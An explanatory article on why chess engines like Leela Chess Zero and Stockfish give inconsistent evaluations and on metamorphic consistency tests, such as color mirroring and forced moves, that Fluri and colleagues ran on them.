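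At each position, the visit follows the move with the highest Q + U. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the formula for U:

U = c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

- Q is the average evaluation from all visits that went through the move, from the point of view of the player choosing it.
- U is a bonus for moves that the search has explored little.
- P is the policy's probability for the move.
- N is the number of visits that went through the move.
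- N_total is the number of visits to the position where the choice takes place.
- c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose our example position has had 100 visits. Bb5 has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, while Bc4 has 0.2, 20 visits and 0.08. With c = 1.5, Bb5 gets a bonus of 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.111, for a total of 0.211. Bc4 gets 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/21 = 0.143, for a total of 0.223. The next visit goes to Bc4, although both its average and its policy probability are lower. An unvisited move has no average yet, so Leela uses the average of the position before it, minus a penalty.

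When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits and reports that move's average value as its evaluation. In the forum thread *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation* (2019), a developer who posts as crem explains an example line of Leela's output, in which the network alone gives the position after 1. e4 a value of -0.12 and the average after 329 visits is -0.23.

Because Leela averages the results of its visits to a move, its evaluation changes gradually when the search finds a strong reply. Suppose that the first ten visits to a move average +0.5, and then the search finds a reply that makes the move worth -0.8. After ten visits to that reply, the average is still only -0.15. After 90, it is -0.67. Alpha-beta search would switch to -0.8 at once. If Leela stops soon after finding such a reply in one position, and hasn't found it in an equivalent one, the two evaluations can be far apart,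 though they would eventually converge with more visits.

### What the networks learn to predict

Leela trains on games it plays against itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that, for each position, the policy learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves, and the value output learns to predict the game's final result. If White won, every position in the game counts as a win for White, including any that Black could have won with better play.

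These labels are useful because there are so many of them. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If 40% of the games from a group of indistinguishable positions are wins, 35% are draws and 25% are losses, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. The value output is therefore an expected-score evaluation, which estimates how often each result happens when Leela plays itself under training conditions, not what would happen under perfect play.

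Monroe and colleagues trained their network of 191 million parameters on games from an April 2024 training run, in which a smaller network searched 600 nodes per move. A perfect predictor would still get some results wrong, because these games involve chance. In tests with very small networks, the best predicted the result correctly in 89% of positions.

Stockfish's networks learn mainly from existing evaluations of positions. The first network, in 2020, learned to reproduce the evaluations that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. It could do in one step some of what had previously required a search. For Stockfish 18, the developers used more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, they replaced the old evaluations of all the training positions with Leela's. Stockfish's network therefore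 learns largely by imitating Leela's, which learned to predict game results, so it can copy Leela's mistakes as well as make its own.

### Stored results and the graph-history problem

Different move orders often lead to the same position, as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 do. Stockfish stores results in a transposition table to avoid searching the same position twice. Chess programs generally treat two positions as the same if the pieces, the player to move, and the castling and en passant rights match. A programmer in the forum thread *Identical positions in tree* points out that the rules also depend on the earlier positions and the fifty-move count, but that including them would remove most of the table's benefit.

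A stored evaluation can be wrong for the game in progress. In *handling repetition in the hash question*, Oliver quotes an example from the programmer Uri Blass. White has a king on f1, a queen on h3 and pawns on h2, h4 and h5. Black, to move, has a king on e8, a rook on a2 and a bishop on a7. The search tries a rook check on a1, White's king goes to g2, the rook checks again on a2, and the king returns to f1. The board has repeated, so the program counts this line as a draw. If it stores "draw" for the board, it will use that result whenever it reaches the same board, even without a repetition. But White is winning, because the king can answer the first check by going to e2.

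The graph-history interaction problem can occur when a search stores a result for a position and reuses it after reaching that position by a different path. *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004) describes two forms of the error. In Blass's example, the search applies a result that depends on a repetition to a line without one. In the reverse case, it applies a result from a line without a repetition to a line with one, and misses a draw. Storing a separate result for every path to a position would prevent both errors, but in one attempt to solve Go on a 4×4 board, it made the searches more than 1,000 times larger. Kishimoto and Müller instead recheck a stored win or loss when the program reaches the position by a new path, which takes little extra computation. This guarantees that proven wins and losses are correct, but ordinary evaluations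 can still be wrong.

The fifty-move count causes similar errors. *Graph History Interaction 2 questions* (MikeB, 2019) explains that a position may be a forced mate if the last capture was recent and a draw if the count is nearly full. Stockfish's code has what its programmers call a "partial workaround". Once 90 plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move, the main search no longer stops early because of a stored result. It also does not rely on a stored mate that would take longer than the fifty-move rule allows.

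Two equivalent positions can get different evaluations because the search reached the same stored position by different routes. The transposition table also carries over from one analysis to the next unless the user clears it. Leela's network receives repetitions and the fifty-move count as input, so it can at least distinguish positions that differ in these respects.

### Several threads at once

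The same engine can evaluate the same position differently on different runs. Stockfish usually runs several threads, which are parts of a program that work at the same time. They all search the current position and share the transposition table. Small differences in timing determine which thread stores a result first, and that result can change what the other threads search. When the search ends, Stockfish selects one thread's answer, unless the user has set a fixed depth or asked for several lines. Even on a single thread, a time limit can produce differences, because the engine may search more nodes on one run than on another.

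Leela has a similar problem. A graphics card works best when it evaluates many positions together, so the search has to choose several positions before the first has been evaluated. Leela adds each unfinished visit to the move's visit count, N, but leaves its average evaluation, Q, unchanged. This lowers the move's bonus and steers the next visit toward other moves. The tree therefore depends on which results have come back when the search makes each choice.

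A gap between the evaluations of two equivalent positions means little if repeated runs on one of them differ by as much. Testers can measure this variation by running each position several times, and can avoid most of it in Stockfish by using one thread, a fixed number of nodes and a cleared memory.

### Selection bias

A search can give evaluations that are too high even if the network's errors average out to zero. Suppose that White has two equally good moves, each with a correct evaluation of 0. The network gives them X and Y, which are independent and normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s. The search takes the larger one:

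max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X - Y|/2

The first term is 0 on average. The difference X - Y has standard deviation s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable centered on 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The second term therefore averages

½ × s√2 × √(2/π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

Choosing the move with the highest evaluation favors moves whose errors happen to be positive, which makes the position look better than it is. Suppose White has two equally good moves, and the errors in their evaluations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.20 pawns. White's position then looks 0.11 pawns too good on average. With ten equally good moves, the average bias is 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.31 pawns.

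Black chooses the lowest evaluation, which biases the result downward. If each of White's two moves allows two equally good replies, a search two plies deep underestimates White's position by about 0.10s on average, while a search one ply deep overestimates it by 0.56s.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the network overestimates White's attack after one move, it probably does so after the other. When the two errors have a correlation of r, the bias shrinks to 0.56s × √(1 - r), which is 0.18s for a correlation of 0.9. Leela's averaging also reduces the bias, since no single evaluation determines the result, but the search still gives extra visits to moves that the network overestimates.

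A bias in favor of the player to move raises that player's evaluation by the same amount, on average, in a position and in its mirror image. The two evaluations can therefore match even when both are too high, so comparing them won't reveal the bias.

### When deeper search makes evaluations worse

Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that searching deeper can make evaluations less accurate, an effect known as search pathology. A simple model shows how this can happen even though deeper searches look at more of the game.

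Suppose that every position is a win or a loss, that each player always has two moves, and that the values of the positions at the end of the search are independent. The player to move wins in 61.8% of those positions, the share that stays the same from one ply to the next. Suppose also that the evaluation function outputs only "win" or "loss" and is wrong 5% of the time.

A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. To recognize the loss, a one-ply search has to evaluate both positions correctly, and it fails 1 - 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. In won positions, it fails only 3.7% of the time. Overall, the error rate rises from 5% to 6.0%. Repeating the calculation gives 7.3% at two plies, 8.7% at three and 10.6% at four.

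The model's weak point is its assumption that the results of neighboring positions are independent. In chess, if White is a rook ahead, White is usually still winning after most of the available moves. At the other extreme from independence, both moves from a position always lead to the same result. The search then mistakes a win for a loss only if it misjudges both moves, and after two plies both kinds of error fall from 5% to below 1%. Nau and Beal each later showed that this kind of similarity between neighboring positions can remove the pathology.

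Deeper search also helps in chess because many lines reach positions that are easy to evaluate, whereas in the model the evaluation function is equally bad everywhere. The search may find checkmate, a tablebase position or the end of an exchange, where the evaluation is exact or at least much more reliable.

In practice, deeper search makes chess engines much stronger. Kishimoto and Müller report a strong correlation between depth and playing strength across many games and programs. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a small engine of Leela's type against Stockfish 13:

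| Searches per move | Elo rating on Braun's scale |
|---|---|
| none (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

If pathology were common in chess, the ratings should have fallen at some point as search depth increased. But ratings measure move quality over many games, and the evaluation of a particular position can still get worse before it gets better.

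## What a contradiction between two evaluations proves

Fluri and colleagues state the general rule behind why +0.66 and -2.17 can't both be right for the Carlsen position and its mirror image. Suppose that whenever inputs x₁, x₂, ... satisfy a condition P, the true answers y₁, y₂, ... must satisfy a condition Q. If a program's outputs for such inputs break Q, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers would satisfy Q.

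In the Carlsen example, P is "x₂ is the color-swapped mirror image of x₁" and Q is "y₂ = -y₁". One pair that satisfies P but not Q is enough to prove an error, whereas proving that an engine never breaks the rule would mean covering every position. Fluri and colleagues mainly use conditions that hold without exception, so every violation of those conditions is a real error, but their tests miss any error that violates none of the conditions they check.

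Software testers have used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, since 1998. The computer scientist Tsong Yueh Chen lists compilers, online search engines and deep learning programs among its applications.

What a contradiction proves depends on what the evaluation means. If it's an estimate of the game value, the evaluations of a position and its mirror image must be exact opposites. If it's an expected score, they must be opposites only if the players handle both positions equally well. Stockfish doesn't always play a position and its mirror image the same way, so its true expected scores against itself could differ a little, but they could hardly differ as much as in the Carlsen example. After conversion to the newer unit, the 2026 model gives expected scores there of roughly 54% for White in one position and 98% for Black in the other.

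If evaluations only rank moves, the contradiction proves nothing, since only the order of the numbers within one position matters.

A wrong evaluation is not necessarily a programming bug. Martin and colleagues argue that engines are designed to give the best overall evaluation once the search is complete, not to be accurate at every depth, and they call the discrepancies a feature of the search. This is compatible with what Fluri and colleagues claim, because code can do exactly what its programmers intended and still return a wrong number.

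### Checks that follow from the rules

All the symmetry checks rest on one argument. Suppose a transformation turns each position into another so that the legal moves correspond one to one and finished games keep their results. Backward induction then starts from the same results and takes the same maximums and minimums at every step, so both positions have the same game value. If the transformation swaps the colors, every result changes sign and White's choices become Black's, so the game value changes sign too.

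The table gives the main checks, with all values from White's point of view:

| Check | Where it applies | Game values must be |
|---|---|---|
| Color mirror: flip the board top to bottom, swap the colors, give the move to the other side | any position | opposite |
| Left-right mirror | positions without castling rights | equal |
| Rotation, or reflection in any axis or diagonal | positions without pawns or castling rights | equal |
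| Forced move | positions with only one legal move | equal before and after the move |
| Recommended move | any position | equal before and after, if the move is best |

The color mirror works with pawns on the board because White's pawns move up and Black's move down, and the flip swaps the two. It also keeps the kings' starting squares on the e-file, so castling still works as long as the tester transfers the castling rights to the other color.

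A left-right reflection doesn't change how pawns move, since they advance straight ahead and capture equally on both sides. But it takes a king from e1 to d1, where the rules don't allow castling. A 90-degree rotation would make pawns move sideways. Without pawns or castling rights, nothing in the rules depends on direction, so all eight orientations of a position (four rotations, each with its reflection) must have the same game value.

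The forced-move check holds because a position is worth as much as its best legal move, and here there is only one. Leela scores each position from the point of view of the player to move, so +0.4 before the move should become -0.4 after it. The check is also exact for expected scores under fixed conditions, because every game that continues from the first position passes through the second.

When an engine's evaluation changes after its recommended move, either evaluation or the recommendation could be wrong. The direction of the change helps show which. A move can't improve the game value for the player who makes it, because that value already assumes the best move. So if the evaluation rises for that player, at least one of the two evaluations must misestimate the game value. If it falls, the recommended move may be the mistake.

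For expected scores, the recommended-move check holds only approximately. Suppose a player finds the best move 80% of the time, leaving an expected score of 0.6, and otherwise makes a mistake that leaves an expected score of 0.1. Before the move, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. After the best move, it is 0.6, and both numbers are correct. The expected score would stay the same only if the player were certain to choose the recommended move.

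Fluri and colleagues estimate the unavoidable discrepancy at around 1/N, where N is the number of plies until the game ends, and don't count such small differences as failures. For example, an evaluation that rises in equal steps from 0 to a win at 1 over 80 plies changes by 0.0125 per ply. But 1/N is a typical size, not an upper limit, and the change of 0.1 in the example above is much larger.

### Plausible checks that are wrong

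A violation proves nothing unless P implies Q. Méndez and colleagues also used a check based on the idea that a stronger piece never worsens a side's position. In Martin and colleagues' description, replacing a rook or bishop with a queen "can only improve" the evaluation for that side, since a queen can make every move that a rook or bishop can.

Replacing a piece with a stronger one can make a position worse, so a perfect engine would fail a check that assumes it can't. Suppose White has a king on c7 and a rook on e3, Black has only a king on a8, and it is Black's move. White's king guards b7 and b8, so Black has to play Ka7, and White replies Ra3, which is checkmate. If White has a queen on e3 instead of the rook, the queen attacks a7 as well. Black then has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

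Having the move can also be a disadvantage. In one example, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, and Black has a king on e8. If Black is to move, the only legal move is Kf7, and White wins by playing Kd7 and then promoting the pawn. If White is to move, the only way to protect the pawn is Ke6, which is stalemate, so the position is a draw.

Rules like these can still help find suspicious evaluations. Fluri and colleagues point out that testers can use rules whose violations aren't always real errors, as long as someone checks the violations afterwards. In chess, a tablebase could check them for positions with few pieces.

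A check based on a valid symmetry can still go wrong if the tester compares diagrams instead of positions. Under Article 9 of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, two positions are the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and all the possible moves are the same. Two identical diagrams can therefore show different positions if a player has the right to castle or capture en passant in only one of them. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* cites a composed ending in which White's drawing line includes castling on the seventh move. White couldn't castle in the left-right reflection of that ending.

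Whether a position is won can also depend on the history of the game. In the position with the rook on e3, White wins if the fifty-move count has just restarted. But if 99 plies have passed since the last capture or pawn move, Black can write down Ka7, which completes fifty moves by each side, and claim a draw before White can give mate.

Repetition has a similar effect. If a position has already occurred twice and White's only winning line leads back into it, Black can claim a draw on its third occurrence, although the same board set up from scratch is a win. For a fair test, the tester should therefore give both positions equivalent histories, most easily by setting up both as new games with the same fifty-move count. To compare a position with the one after a forced or recommended move, the tester should play the move on the board, because setting up the resulting position separately would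 lose the history.

Finally, the position has to be legal. Martin and colleagues report that some of the randomly generated positions in the original dataset had both kings in check. Stockfish crashed on some illegal positions and returned an evaluation for others. The rules don't say how a game continues with both kings in check, so an evaluation of such a position can't be right or wrong.

### How large the error must be

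The size of a contradiction gives a minimum size for the error. Let e₁ and e₂ be the evaluations of two equivalent positions, after changing the sign of one if the colors are swapped, and let t be the correct evaluation that they share. If the two evaluations differ by d, then

|e₁ - t| + |e₂ - t| ≥ |e₁ - e₂| = d

because going from e₁ to e₂ by way of t can't be shorter than going directly. Two errors that add up to at least d can't both be smaller than d/2. In the Carlsen example, the evaluations are 0.66 and 2.17 after the change of sign, so d is 1.51 and at least one evaluation is off by 0.755 pawns or more. The smallest possible error occurs when the truth lies exactly halfway between the two. With more than two equivalent positions, the same argument applies to the highest and lowest evaluations, so testing more orientations can only strengthen the bound.

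There is no corresponding maximum. If the two evaluations agree, d is 0 and both can be wrong by any amount.

A contradiction is still a fault if an evaluation expresses confidence in an unknown game value. Imagine a bet that pays 1 if White wins with perfect play, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose an engine's evaluations set the price of this bet at 0.60 on one board and 0.80 on an equivalent board. A trader could buy the bet at 0.60 and sell it at 0.80, gaining 0.20 whatever the game value is.

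The size of d depends on the scale. For Stockfish, +0.50 and +1.50 seriously contradict each other about the result, because one predicts a draw and the other a win. Evaluations of +10.00 and +11.00 are also one pawn apart, but both mean a practically certain win.

Méndez and colleagues handle this with two tolerances. A pair x and y fails only if the absolute difference |x - y| and the relative difference |x - y| / (|x| + |y|) both exceed their tolerances. A common choice is 25 centipawns and 0.25. With these, 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns pass because their relative difference is only 0.05, while 50 and 150 fail because theirs is 0.5. The Carlsen pair fails with an absolute difference of 151 and a relative difference of 0.53. The absolute tolerance is necessary because any two evaluations with opposite signs have a relative difference of 1, even +1 and -1 centipawn.

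### Averaging equivalent positions

A contradiction doesn't reveal which evaluation is better, but you can often get a better one by averaging. Let e₁, ..., eₙ be the evaluations of n equivalent positions, again with matching signs, and let ē be their average. Write each error as (eᵢ - ē) + (ē - t) and square it. When you average over all n positions, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average add up to zero. This leaves

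average of (eᵢ - t)² = (ē - t)² + average of (eᵢ - ē)²

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of the separate squared errors. For example, suppose the evaluations are 0.2 and 0.8 and the correct one is 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average evaluation is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.04.

In this example, 0.8 alone would have been better than the average, but you would have had to know which evaluation to choose. Averaging is better than picking one at random, by exactly the spread between the evaluations. Averaging can't remove an error that all the evaluations share.

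KataGo uses a form of this averaging. By default, it randomly rotates or reflects the board each time its network evaluates a position, which is valid because Go's rules don't depend on the board's orientation. Its search then averages evaluations made in different orientations, so errors that depend on orientation partly cancel. This isn't quite the average in the formula, because the evaluations in different orientations are mostly of different positions in the search tree.

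Stockfish's network instead gives a position and its left-right reflection the same evaluation by putting both into one standard orientation. This removes the contradiction but lacks the benefit of averaging, since the network may evaluate the standard orientation less accurately than the other. To get that benefit, chess players can analyze a position and its color mirror separately, clearing the engine's memory in between, and average the results.

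### Errors that pass the checks

An evaluator that scores every position 0, meaning equal, passes every check in the table above, because 0 is its own negative and the score never changes after a move. This is an extreme example of why, as Fluri and colleagues warn, finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors.

Some errors pass one check and fail another. Suppose that an evaluator would be perfect except for one fault:

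| Fault | Color mirror | Forced move |
|---|---|---|
| adds 0.2 in White's favor everywhere | fails by 0.4 | passes |
| adds 0.2 in favor of the player to move | passes | fails by 0.4 |
| halves every evaluation | passes | passes |

The bonus for White stays with White when the colors are swapped, so the two evaluations are no longer opposites. The bonus for the player to move switches sides with the colors, so comparing mirror images doesn't reveal it. But the bonus also switches sides after a forced move, so the evaluations before and after the move are no longer equal. Halving every evaluation keeps equal numbers equal and opposite numbers opposite, so no check that only tests whether evaluations are equal or opposite can detect it.

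To find such an error, you need some positions where you know the right answer. Finished games are enough, at least in principle. Suppose that an evaluator e has two properties:

1. At every finished game, e gives the actual result.
2. At every other position, e equals the evaluation of the best successor, meaning the highest evaluation one move away if White is to move and the lowest if Black is.

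Then e gives the correct game value everywhere. The proof is by induction on the largest number of plies the game can still last. This number is finite because the FIDE laws end a game automatically when a position occurs for the fifth time or when each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If the number is 0, the game is over and e is correct by property 1. Now suppose e is correct at every position where the game can last fewer than n plies, and take a position where it can last n. Its successors all have fewer than n plies left, so e is correct at all of them. The evaluation of the best successor is therefore the position's true game value, and by property 2 e returns that value.

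So if an engine is right about finished games but wrong about some position, then its evaluation of that position, or of a later one, conflicts with its evaluation of that position's best successor.

A position has to include the game's history here. Suppose each side's only legal moves take one piece out and back, so the game keeps cycling through the same four boards. If the evaluator ignores history, property 2 requires only that all four boards get the same number, which could be any number. If positions include the history, the repetitions eventually end the game in a draw, which has value 0, so every earlier position must also have value 0.

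Endgame tablebases don't store the history, so programmers verify them with an extra number, the number of moves to mate. In *Verifiability of endgame tablebases*, Charmant asked whether anyone could check a claimed forced mate in 545 moves without relying on the tablebase. The programmer H. G. Muller replied by describing the usual way to verify a whole table. Every position listed as "won in N" must have a move to one that is "lost in N - 1", every move from a position "lost in N" must lead to one that is won in N or fewer, and every position "lost in 0" must be checkmate. Because each step has to bring the mate closer, positions in a loop can't justify each other's results.

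A check of every entry can still miss errors if its starting points are wrong. Hurd and Haworth describe checks that cover only one type of ending and take the results after a capture from another table. If the program misreads that table, the entries can agree with each other and still be wrong. They also note that the program that checked one widely used set of tables shared 80% of its code with the program that generated them, so the same bug could affect both. As a remedy, they describe an experiment that expressed the laws of chess, excluding pawns and castling, in about 60 logical definitions and used a theorem prover to show that every entry in a set of four-piece tables followed from them.

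Nobody can check every position in chess, and even a complete check would prove less if it allowed a tolerance. Suppose each evaluation may differ from that of the best successor by up to 0.05 on Leela's scale, the smallest difference that Fluri and colleagues report. Each ply can then add 0.05 to the error. After 40 plies the total can reach 2, the full distance from a loss to a win, even though every step stays within the tolerance.

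Checking only a sample proves even less. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The value of a situation should equal the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows, reduced slightly because it lies in the future. They prove that if this equation holds everywhere, all the values are correct. But if the sample leaves out even one relevant situation, the equation can hold exactly throughout the sample while the values are wrong by any amount.

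One example has two situations and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The data contain only the step from the first situation to the second. If values are reduced by 1% per step, the equation requires the first value to be 99% of the second. A program that gives 100 to the first situation and about 101 to the second can therefore satisfy it exactly, although both values are wrong. Similarly, a chess engine can give +0.9 both to a position and to the position after its recommended move when both are lost.

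Fujimoto and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. On standard test tasks, programs trained to make the two sides of the equation agree had the smallest disagreements, but their values were less accurate than those from a method with larger disagreements. A consistency check is therefore less informative about an engine trained to pass it.

A random sample with no failures puts a likely upper limit on how often a check fails. If 400,000 positions drawn at random from all legal positions passed, you could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 3 in 400,000, because at any higher rate, at least 95% of such samples would contain a failure. But there are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, so there could still be up to about 3.6 × 10^39 failures.

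## Consistency tests on Leela Chess Zero

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran the main checks on Leela using hundreds of thousands of positions. Leela passed most of the time, but every check turned up some positions where at least one evaluation had to be badly wrong.

The researchers used version 0.29 of Leela, with a network from a training run that began on 3 April 2022, according to the Leela Chess Zero project's wiki. The network was convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighborhoods of squares to represent the whole board. This design is older than the transformer described above. Each evaluation used 400 nodes. To keep random variation from looking like a contradiction, the researchers ran the search on one thread and had the graphics card evaluate one position at a time. Some variation remained in the card's arithmetic, but they considered it negligible.

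The researchers measured the gap between two evaluations that should match, after changing the sign of one where necessary. Leela's scale runs from -1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a gap of 0.05 equals 2.5 percentage points of expected score. A gap of 1 equals the difference between a certain draw and a certain win, and means that at least one evaluation is off by 0.5 or more.

The tests compared evaluations rather than chosen moves because moves are a poor guide to whether two evaluations agree. Two evaluators can judge a position completely differently and still pick the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good moves.

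For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces, more than five of them neither kings nor pawns. The check that rotates and reflects the board needs positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 random boards for it. Each side had the same four pieces, including the king.

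### How often Leela failed

The table gives the share of positions with a gap above each threshold:

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
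| Color mirror | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small gaps are common and large ones are rare. The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 boards, and the 0.03% in the second is about 120 positions. In the worst examples shown for rotation and mirroring, the estimated chance of winning changes by up to 69 percentage points.

The rows are not quite comparable, because each pawnless board had seven chances to fail and each position in the mirror check had only one. The researchers applied seven rotations and reflections to each pawnless board and kept the largest gap. But dividing 20.2% by seven to adjust for this still gives 2.9%, about seven times the failure rate for mirroring.

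### Why mirroring fails least

The mirroring test probably fails least because Leela's network receives almost the same input for a position and its color-swapped mirror image. The two inputs differ only in the number that records whether Black is to move.

Some descriptions of the input suggest otherwise. *UniMaia* (2026) and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) both label the castling rights as White's and Black's, which would mean they change places too. The source code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, instead assigns them to the player to move and the opponent, so they stay where they are.

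The one number that changes can still affect the network's output. A slight difference in that output can send the next visit to a different move, after which the two searches may diverge. This seldom has much effect, since only about 40 of the 400,000 positions had a gap above 0.25.

A rotation changes the input much more, and the network gets little training in treating rotated boards alike, because the training games nearly always have pawns on the board. Version 0.25 introduced an optional input format meant to give trivially equivalent positions the same input, according to a release note quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*. The 20.2% failure rate suggests that the tested network didn't use this format.

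Leela's averaging is probably part of the reason that forced and recommended moves fail more often than mirroring. Suppose a player has only one legal move and the opponent then has two replies. The search makes 300 visits to the better reply, which average 0.40 for the opponent, and 100 visits to the other, which average 0.10. Before the forced move, the evaluation averages all 400 visits, giving 0.325. After it, Leela reports the average for the best reply alone, which is 0.40. The gap of 0.075 exceeds the lowest threshold although the search has found nothing new. Mirroring avoids this problem because both searches start at the same point in the game and average in the same way.

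### The Re8 blunder

Averaging can't explain the largest gaps. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. When the researchers played Re8 and ran a new search, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to force mate.

The researchers quote winning chances here because they are easier to read than Leela's scale. If q is the evaluation and d the probability of a draw, then

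P(win) = (q + 1 - d) / 2

A 68% chance of winning leaves at most 32% for a loss, so the first evaluation was between 0.36 and 0.68. In the second, Black had no chance of winning, so the evaluation for Black was between -1 and 0. If the second search calculated the mate as certain, its evaluation was -1, and the gap between the two evaluations was at least 1.36.

The first search divided 400 nodes among all of Black's moves and White's replies to each of them. If the network's policy gave the right reply to Re8 a low probability, the search may have barely explored it. The second search started from the position after Re8, so all 400 nodes went to positions that could follow that move.

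The 68% was certainly wrong about Re8. It may have been about right for the original position, since Black may have had a better move. For many contradictions, it is unclear whether correct evaluations would have changed the engine's play, but this one revealed a move that could have lost the game.

### More search

To see whether stronger play brings consistency, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of nodes:

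| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

The first hundred nodes greatly reduce the number of large gaps, and progress is slower after that. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes divides the number of failures by 3 at the lowest threshold and by about 6.6 at a threshold of 0.25.

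On a log-log plot, the failure rates fall in nearly a straight line, so they are roughly proportional to N^(-k), where N is the number of nodes. For gaps above 0.05, k is about log 3 / log 8, or 0.53. If the trend continued, reducing these failures to a tenth would take nearly 80 times as many nodes, compared with about 12 times as many for gaps above 0.25. The rate for large gaps may fall faster because many of them come from a missed tactic, which a longer search can find, while some of the small ones come from averaging.

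### Breeding bad positions

Random sampling is inefficient for finding inconsistencies that occur once in several thousand positions, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and random change. The candidates were pawnless boards, and a board's fitness was the difference between its evaluation and that of the same board rotated by 180 degrees.

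Each run started with 1,000 random boards. In every generation, the algorithm favored the boards with the largest gaps and paired them up. It then swapped some pieces between paired boards, for example one board's knights for the other's bishops, while keeping material equal on both sides. Finally, it altered each board slightly by moving a piece, replacing a piece for both sides, turning the board or changing the player to move. After at most 20 generations, it began again with new boards, until it had examined 50,000 boards.

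Leela used 1,600 nodes for this experiment:

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random boards | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling but many more large ones. The paper's main figure, up to nine times as many failures, matches the first run's rates of 0.09% for the algorithm and 0.01% for random sampling. In a sample of 50,000, those rates amount to about 45 boards and 5 boards, so the factor of nine is uncertain. The second run did even better and also found a gap above 1, which random sampling at 1,600 nodes never did.

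These percentages don't measure how common such boards are, because the algorithm was searching for them. Boards in one population are also related, so a hundred failures may be variations on a handful of positions. The experiment does show that an engine with a low failure rate in a random sample can still be vulnerable to someone who searches for its failures. Fluri and colleagues expect failures in stronger systems to become so rare that only a guided search will find them, and they aren't sure that such a search will be efficient enough.

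### The same tests on Stockfish

The researchers also tested Stockfish 15.1, which can evaluate positions with either its network or an older formula that programmers wrote by hand.

The researchers matched the engines by playing strength because their node counts mean different things. They adjusted Stockfish's node limit until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela at 400 nodes. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes per move with its network, some 200 times as many as Leela, and about 4.1 million with the handwritten formula. They then tested the formula again with only 81,000 nodes to find out whether the formula or the extra nodes made the difference.

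Each cell gives the share of positions with a gap above 0.05, followed by the share above 0.5:

| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 4.1 million nodes | Formula, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 25.6% / 1.1% | 17.0% / 0.2% | 23.2% / 1.2% |
| Color mirror | 25.0% / 0.9% | 16.4% / 0.2% | 25.8% / 1.0% |
| Forced move | 11.1% / 0.8% | 15.6% / 0.4% | 25.0% / 1.9% |
| Rotations and reflections | 7.5% / 1.8% | 3.7% / 0.4% | 25.9% / 6.9% |

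At equal strength, the old formula was mostly more consistent than the network. When both searched the same number of nodes, this advantage disappeared, and the formula was much less consistent on forced moves and rotations. The researchers take this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

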